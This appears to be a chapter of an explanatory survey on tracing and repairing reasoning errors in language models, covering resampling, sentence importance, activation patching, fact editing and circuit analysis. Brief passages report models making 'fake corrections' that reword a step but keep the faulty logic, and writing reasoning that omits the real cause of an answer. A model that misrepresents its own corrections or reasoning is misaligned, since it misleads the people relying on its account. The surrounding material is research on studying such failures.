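Resampling measures a token's influence without anyone having to judge whether a step is true. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. Their algorithm has five steps:

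1. Generate one answer, the base path, and record the probabilities of the leading candidates at every position.
2. At each position, take up to ten candidates with a probability of at least 5 percent.
3. For each candidate, keep the base path up to that position, add the candidate and sample 30 continuations.
4. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Look for positions at which the distribution of final answers changes abruptly.

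The distribution at position t is an average over the candidates w, weighted by their probabilities:

o(t) = Σ_w P(w) · o(t, w)

Here o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after candidate w. Suppose " Lyon" has a probability of 0.6 and never leads to the Seine, while " Paris" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the Seine in 27 of 30 continuations. Before the choice, the probability of the right answer is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This falls to zero once the model writes " Lyon". To find such drops, Bigelow and colleagues measure how far each distribution is from the one at the start of the answer. They then fit a statistical model that divides this series into segments, and count a change as real if at least one change is more than nine times as probable as no change.

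In one case, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, nearly all continuations ended with Sara's name. An estimate of the model's confidence would be about 40 percent at the first token but about 100 percent at the last.

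Some forks occur where a reader would be unlikely to look for an error. In a problem about electricity costs, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption". A parenthesis is not a false statement, so a fork shows only where the outcome was still open, not necessarily where the model made a mistake.

The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero for questions about coin flips to 63 percent for questions about joining the last letters of four names. It was 27 percent for school mathematics and 43 percent for exam questions from MMLU. In most of the remaining answers, the model favoured one outcome throughout. If that outcome is wrong, the cause is probably in the prompt or in what the model has learned, and resampling the text won't locate it.

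The analysis used about a million tokens per answer, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5, so Bigelow and colleagues examined only about 30 questions per task. The estimates may also be noisier than expected from 30 continuations. The formula weights each continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations are already sampled more often, so a few continuations could dominate the result.

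### Uncertain tokens that are not forks

Looking for tokens with high entropy finds forks with less compute, but it also picks out choices that don't affect the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives the example of a position where the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's".

The method therefore uses entropy only to choose which positions to test. It takes the five positions with the highest entropy in an answer, tries three alternative tokens at each and samples ten continuations per alternative. That makes 150 continuations per answer, far fewer than testing every token would require. A position counts as a fork if more than half of the continuations from at least one alternative reach a different final answer.

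The method misses any fork outside those five positions. Pang and colleagues also don't compare the results with continuations from the original token. They generated the original answer greedily but sampled the continuations at a temperature of 0.7. If sampling alone changes the answer more than half the time, almost any token will look like a fork.

Zhu and colleagues found that entropy spikes where failures begin. To see whether those failures were avoidable, they returned to the last valid paragraph of each failed trace and sampled new continuations. For more than 20 percent of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. A right answer was therefore still possible in those cases, but not necessarily likely. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

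### Which sentences matter

Models trained to reason at length write thousands of tokens, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead of single tokens in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten competition problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

From the start of each sentence, they generated 100 continuations, in which the model wrote a new sentence and then finished the solution. Some of the new sentences only reworded the original, so the comparison uses those with a different meaning. A sentence's importance is

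importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. Testing every sentence of one solution takes about 30 million tokens if continuations are, on average, half as long as the solution.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations when measured by resampling. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will probably do that calculation anyway.

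One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial reasoning led toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is written as 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model's plan changed to converting the number to decimal first. The model later identified the conflict between 19 and 20 and explained it. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 did not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

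Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads the model to write. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, averaging 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention to a sentence also creates a condition the model wasn't trained on.

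The study does not specifically examine how errors arise or are corrected. All 20 solutions are to problems on which the model was uncertain, so the ranking of sentence types may not hold for errors that a model makes every time.

### Inserting a step

A researcher can also write the replacement step. Replacing a step in a wrong solution with a correct one tests whether the original step caused the failure. The researcher can also put an error into a correct solution to test whether an error at that step is enough to cause a wrong answer. An irrelevant sentence of similar length is a useful control, because any interruption may change what the model writes next.

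Replacing a wrong step with a correct one may give the model a fact it lacked, as a cue can when it contains the start of the answer. If "The capital of France is Paris" fixes the answer about the river, the model still might not have been able to produce that sentence itself. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes all the replacements.

Errors inserted into correct solutions can be unrealistically easy to detect. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed one operator or number in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, then tested whether a trained scoring model could find the change. The best scores were between 65.5 and 86.1 percent, depending on the underlying model. But each solution kept its original final answer, which contradicted the changed step. When a model makes a real mistake, the rest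 of its solution usually builds on that mistake.

Jiang and colleagues corrected real errors by hand, using trees that link each later error to the parent error that led to it. When they corrected only a later error, its parent continued to produce new ones. Correcting the error at the root slowed the tree's growth, even after that error had led to others. The links are a language model's judgements, but the corrections are interventions, and their results give the links some support.

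Qwen3-8B was also tested on whether it could repair an early error after a prompt pointed out that something was wrong. While still writing its first solution, it corrected the error in 67.1 percent of cases. In 32.4 percent it made a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing with the faulty logic. Once it had moved on to alternative solutions, it made fake corrections in 64.2 percent of cases and refused to correct the error in another 31.1 percent. A sentence that begins with "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model has corrected its error.

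### Asking a model to find its own mistake

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a model could identify the faulty step directly. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on the models' own wrong solutions. The researchers told each model that the final answer was wrong and asked for the first error. In one condition, the solution had numbered steps and the model gave a number. In the other, the solution was continuous text and the model had to quote the passage where the error began.

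To judge the replies, the researchers had three Claude models independently locate the first error. They used the step that at least two models chose, or the median if all three differed. All three chose the same step in 68 percent of cases, and their choices were within two steps of each other in 86 percent. The 86 percent figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the typical solution had only 5 to 10 steps. Three models from one developer may also make the same mistakes, and Samanta and colleagues do not treat the models' consensus as ground truth.

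| | Numbered steps | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| No usable location | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Location at or before the reference error | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Location after the reference error, models of 14 billion parameters or more | 25% | 30% |

The last row covers only solutions for which both methods gave a usable location.

Numbering helps mainly because a number is easier to give than an exact quotation, and a quotation that didn't match the text counted as a failure. If the first two rows cover the same attempts, leaving out the failures gives almost equal rates of about 66 and 65 percent. The larger models did locate errors somewhat better with numbers, but the smaller ones showed no clear benefit.

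When the models deleted everything from the chosen step onwards and continued from there, they reached the right answer 2.7 times as often if the remaining text ended before the reference error. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. Step 3 used a faulty approach, but the model chose step 4, so it kept step 3 and got another wrong answer. On the next attempt it chose step 3, used a different approach and found the right distance, 7. The factor of 2.7 is a correlation, and may arise partly because problems on which a model can locate its error are also easier to solve.

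In ordinary use, nobody tells the model that its answer is wrong. When the models had to check their own answers first, they flagged only 55 percent of the wrong answers and accepted 89 percent of the right ones.

### Patching between right and wrong samples

Once resampling has found where right and wrong answers separate, patching can test what differs inside the network. Akarlar's experiments with several samples of one prompt, described above, did this for short answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the first generated token, the most successful patch from a wrong run made a correct run wrong in 87.5 percent of trials, while the most successful patch from a correct run corrected a wrong run in only 33.3 percent. Akarlar concludes that false answers are easy for the model to fall into and hard for it to leave.

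Each figure comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, and is the best of 28 layers. The average over all layers was 68.5 percent for corrupting and 16.0 percent for correcting. Without a patch, a fresh sample was right 10.4 percent of the time. Control patches from another prompt or another wrong answer each gave 12.5 percent.

These controls cover only patches meant to correct wrong runs. If the model is right only about a tenth of the time on these prompts, disturbing a correct run in almost any way might return it to its usual wrong answer. The asymmetry could then reflect how rare correct answers are. To test this explanation, one could patch a vector from an unrelated prompt into correct runs and count how many turn wrong.

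The results also vary between repetitions. Akarlar patched layer 20 at the first generated token in three separate experiments:

| Experiment | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparing tokens | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Comparing numbers of patched tokens | 12.5% | 58.3% |

In the last experiment, patching four tokens in a row raised the number of corrected trials from 3 to 8 of 24 (12.5 to 33.3 percent). Akarlar takes this as evidence that correction requires patching several tokens in a row, but the sample is small, and patching a single token had corrected 7 of 24 trials in another experiment. Akarlar describes the comparison of layers as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

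### When the written reasoning is not the real reasoning

A model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produces its answer. Bogdan and colleagues accept this, and the experiment with the expert's hint showed that models' explanations seldom mention a known cause. A model may settle on a wrong answer early and then write steps that lead to it, in which case the error began before the first false step in the text.

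Resampling works even if the text does not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, because the tokens of every sentence are input for the rest of the answer. If replacing a sentence, even a parenthetical remark, changes the distribution of final answers, that sentence was a cause of the original distribution. This test does not show that the model used the sentence as a reader would, and explaining how the sentence had its effect still requires examining the network's internal computations.

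A sentence that makes no difference is harder to interpret. The model may have done the work internally without using the sentence. Or the sentence may matter, but the model would make the same point a few lines later if it were removed. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully deal with answers that any one of several steps would have been enough to produce.

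## How far a located cause can be trusted, and whether it shows what to repair

People usually trace an error because they want to fix it. Experiments have cast doubt on whether the part of the network where an error arose is the right part to change, and on whether a successful fix proves that the search located the error's source.

### Editing a fact where it seems to be stored

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", and then applies activation patching. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the subject's last token, brought back 8.7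 points. Feed-forward layers mattered much more at that token than attention did.

They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. ROME treats the output matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k represents the subject, and an optimiser searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the matrix to

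W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

so that W′k = v. The matrix C describes the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

This seemed to confirm that tracing finds the right layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and replaced each with a false one, trying nine different layers. Their measure of success was

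rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A rise from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

Tracing did not show where to edit, because edits did not reliably work better at layers where the fact had a stronger tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

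ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. But that can't be the only reason tracing explained so little. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation.

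### Storing, using and overriding a fact

Hase and colleagues explain their puzzling result by saying that tracing and editing have different aims. Tracing is used to find where the network carries a fact during a run. An edit only has to change the output, and since every layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough addition in one layer may override what several others added. Editing a layer can therefore work well even if that layer does not store the fact.

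Overriding a wrong answer may leave the false fact in place. If a model has learned that Lyon is the capital of France, an edit to a late layer might produce " Paris" on the tested prompt while the model still answers " Lyon" to other wordings. The 2024 paper *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that edits made with the ROME method reliably changed the answer to the original wording but did much worse on synonyms and on reversed versions of a fact.

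In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore separated the layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to associate certain athletes with a different sport. They found the lookup layers by training a probe on each layer to predict an athlete's sport and noting where its accuracy rose quickly. Only edits to those layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat edits at other locations by more than 40 percent.

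Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the old facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Where the edit is made therefore seems to matter more for removing a fact than for changing one answer. But when the edits covered all athletes in a sport, most locations worked about equally well.

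The link between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between a layer's tracing effect and the success of edits to that layer was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tried to correct AI agents by retraining only the layers identified by a causal test. This beat ordinary retraining in all three runs with a Qwen model, but failed in several other model families.

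### Neurons to blame and neurons to patch

Programming libraries change, but a model keeps writing code for the version in its training data. For example, it may use a function parameter that a newer release has removed. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired such errors in three code models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks. They gave the repair method a description of the change and a correct solution, then tested whether the repaired model could solve the original task without the description.

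ASTRA feeds the correct solution to the model and finds every token whose logit margin over its strongest competitor is below 5. It scores each feed-forward neuron by the size of its direct contribution to those margins, whether helpful or harmful. It then treats the highest-scoring neurons as the cause of the error and changes the vectors they add to the residual stream.

To check whether these were also the best neurons to change, Gu and colleagues calculated the smallest patch that would correct all the tokens if every neuron in a layer could change. They then listed the neurons that contributed most to that patch and compared the two lists using the Jaccard overlap:

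J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two lists of neurons is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 30 have an overlap of 30/170, or 0.18. The average overlap in the study was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the model and programming language, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated lists. The overlap did not exceed 0.29 in any of 1,332 cases.

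The lists differ because a neuron is blamed only if the vector it adds already affects the choice between the two tokens, whereas a patch can give the neuron a new vector. The choice of which neuron to patch therefore depends on whether it is active at the failing tokens and fairly inactive elsewhere. The second list depends on how the researchers define the smallest patch, so it isn't a definitive answer to where the model should be repaired.

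ASTRA patches the blamed neurons anyway, and the repaired models solved 66.7 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 48.4 percent for the best rival method and 20.1 percent without repair. Patching many different sets of neurons can apparently work. Choosing the neurons with either of two gradient-based scores instead lowered the success rate by 8 and 11 percentage points, respectively, whereas correcting the failing tokens one by one instead of together lowered it by 34. Gu and colleagues did not test randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much identifying the responsible neurons contributes.

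One study measured side effects by repairing a model on one programming problem and then testing it on 32 others. BLEU, a score for how closely text matches a reference, fell by 0.14 and 2.03 percent in the two larger models and by 4.11 percent in the smallest. Every repair started from the original weights, so these figures do not measure the effect of accumulating hundreds of repairs in one model.

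### A clear location that resists correction

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions that go wrong at a single plus or minus sign. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B got a sign wrong and gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83, although the rest of its arithmetic was correct. They used the logit lens to find the layer where the written sign led the other sign by the most. They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at a few late layers and counted how many minus signs became plus signs. The table gives the results for determinants.

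| Model | Errors with the largest lead in the last quarter of layers | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs flipped in right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs across both of the study's tasks, so the effect depends on the specific direction. But in four of the five models, subtracting that direction flipped a larger share of the correct minus signs than of those in wrong solutions. The direction represents the minus sign rather than the mistake, so using it as a general repair would flip many correct signs.

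Phi-4 had the most consistently late decisions and the fewest flips. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a clear location does not make an error easy to correct. However, their measure of location shows only that the lead peaks in the late layers, where output scores usually form. Phi-4's preference for the sign was spread over about 15 layers, with a median lead of 17.8 logits, so its location was arguably unclear.

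A small trial of a repair may predict its effects better than locating the cause within the network. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tried to predict when pushing a model's activations would change an answer without harming related knowledge or other abilities. Measurements of location added little to the predictions. The response to a weak push best predicted the effects of stronger ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on new questions in three small models. That is unsurprising, since the weak push is a milder version of the same intervention, but the test takes little computation.

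### A successful edit is weak evidence of location

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to the location of a cause, is also doubtful. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then edited those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the edit on 16 random heads and found it much less effective. So far, this suggested that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

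Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets now often matched the chosen one, and both did nearly as well as retraining the output matrices of all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 worked as well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The first comparison had been unfair because the simple edit suited the heads chosen with probes. A control location needs an edit optimised as carefully as the one at the suspected location.

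### Several explanations for one behaviour

Different circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate circuit, which is impossible in large models. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be calculated as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

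The researchers listed the possible circuits and tested whether each reproduced the network's output. Many did so without error, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several locations.

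These networks are tiny, but the search was exhaustive, so the ambiguity does not come from a poor search or too little data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts or controls behaviour well enough. Two explanations that fit past answers are a problem for someone repairing an error only if they predict different results for the repair.

Some explanations may not reflect anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points to similar results in AI, where attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This position paper argues for testing each finding against explicit alternatives. One simple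 check is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

The benchmark MIB, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares the methods under common conditions across four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. In a separate test of finding where a model represents a particular variable, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Highly ranked circuit-finding methods find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well, but other circuits might do so too.

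### Four claims about an attention head

Researchers often say that an attention head "performs addition" or "selects the operation". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much evidence supports such claims, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, dates, times and properties of digits.

| Property | What the test requires |
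|---|---|
| Necessary | Setting the head's output to zero harms this kind of task more than others |
| Decodable | A probe can read the task or operation from the head's output |
| Reversible | Restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt undoes most of the harm |
| Transferable | Moving the output into a prompt with a different operation makes the model carry out the original one |

In Qwen's time calculations, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, but by no more than 0.486 on any other kind of task. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage from removing it. Only the transfer test failed. When Quirke moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control output from another subtraction prompt raised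 it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

No head or group of heads passed the transfer test cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a known transferable state. It could when the prompt left the task open, where the state raised success from 27 to 80 percent, but the same state had no effect when the prompt named a different task. The failed transfer tests therefore do not prove that the models lack such a state.

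A head can cause an error without passing all four tests. The transfer test matters for the further claim about what the head was computing.

### A standard of proof for one error

In a fictional example, a model reads a passage that mentions Lyon and then gives Lyon as the capital of France. Patching on five similar prompts points to one attention head in layer 12, and a researcher suspects that this head copies the last city in the passage.

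The first requirement is to write down predictions before running anything else. Without this record, researchers can easily adjust the explanation after each failure. For example, the researcher predicts that the wrong answer will follow the last city mentioned, so replacing Lyon with Toulouse will produce " Toulouse". The researcher also predicts that removing the head will correct at least half of the errors on new prompts, and counts anything under a quarter as a failure. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their criteria in this way before scoring new cases, and 23 of 29 predictions came true. *Human Interventions as Labels* reports two failed predictions about other model families, after which the researchers kept to their rule of not fitting a third.

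The intervention also needs a matched control, in which the researcher removes other heads with outputs of about the same size from the same layer. If removing them corrects just as many answers, there is no reason to single out the suspected head.

Both interventions then need testing on cases that were not used to choose the head, such as 200 questions about other countries. Suppose the unedited model gets 80 of these questions wrong.

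| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Stage sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected head removed | 48 of 80 | 4 of 120 | 0.22 |
| Control head removed, average | 6 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 0.005 |

The suspected head passes the test, since removing it corrects 60 percent of the errors and the controls correct hardly any. But 32 errors remain, so it is not the only cause. Another head may also do some of the copying when this one is removed.

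Finally, independent methods should agree on the cause. Deleting the sentence about Lyon should raise the logit margin, and direct logit attribution should show the head adding support for " Lyon". Agreement between two gradient-based scores would be weaker evidence, because both can have the same fault. In Beekman's master's thesis, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (2026), eight practitioners diagnosing model failures also compared several signals instead of relying on one.

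Such evidence would show that the head helps cause this type of error in this model. Removing the head could still be a bad repair, because the head may copy the right name in many other prompts. The researcher would have to test the repair on unrelated tasks and compare it with simpler repairs, such as telling the model to ignore the passage.
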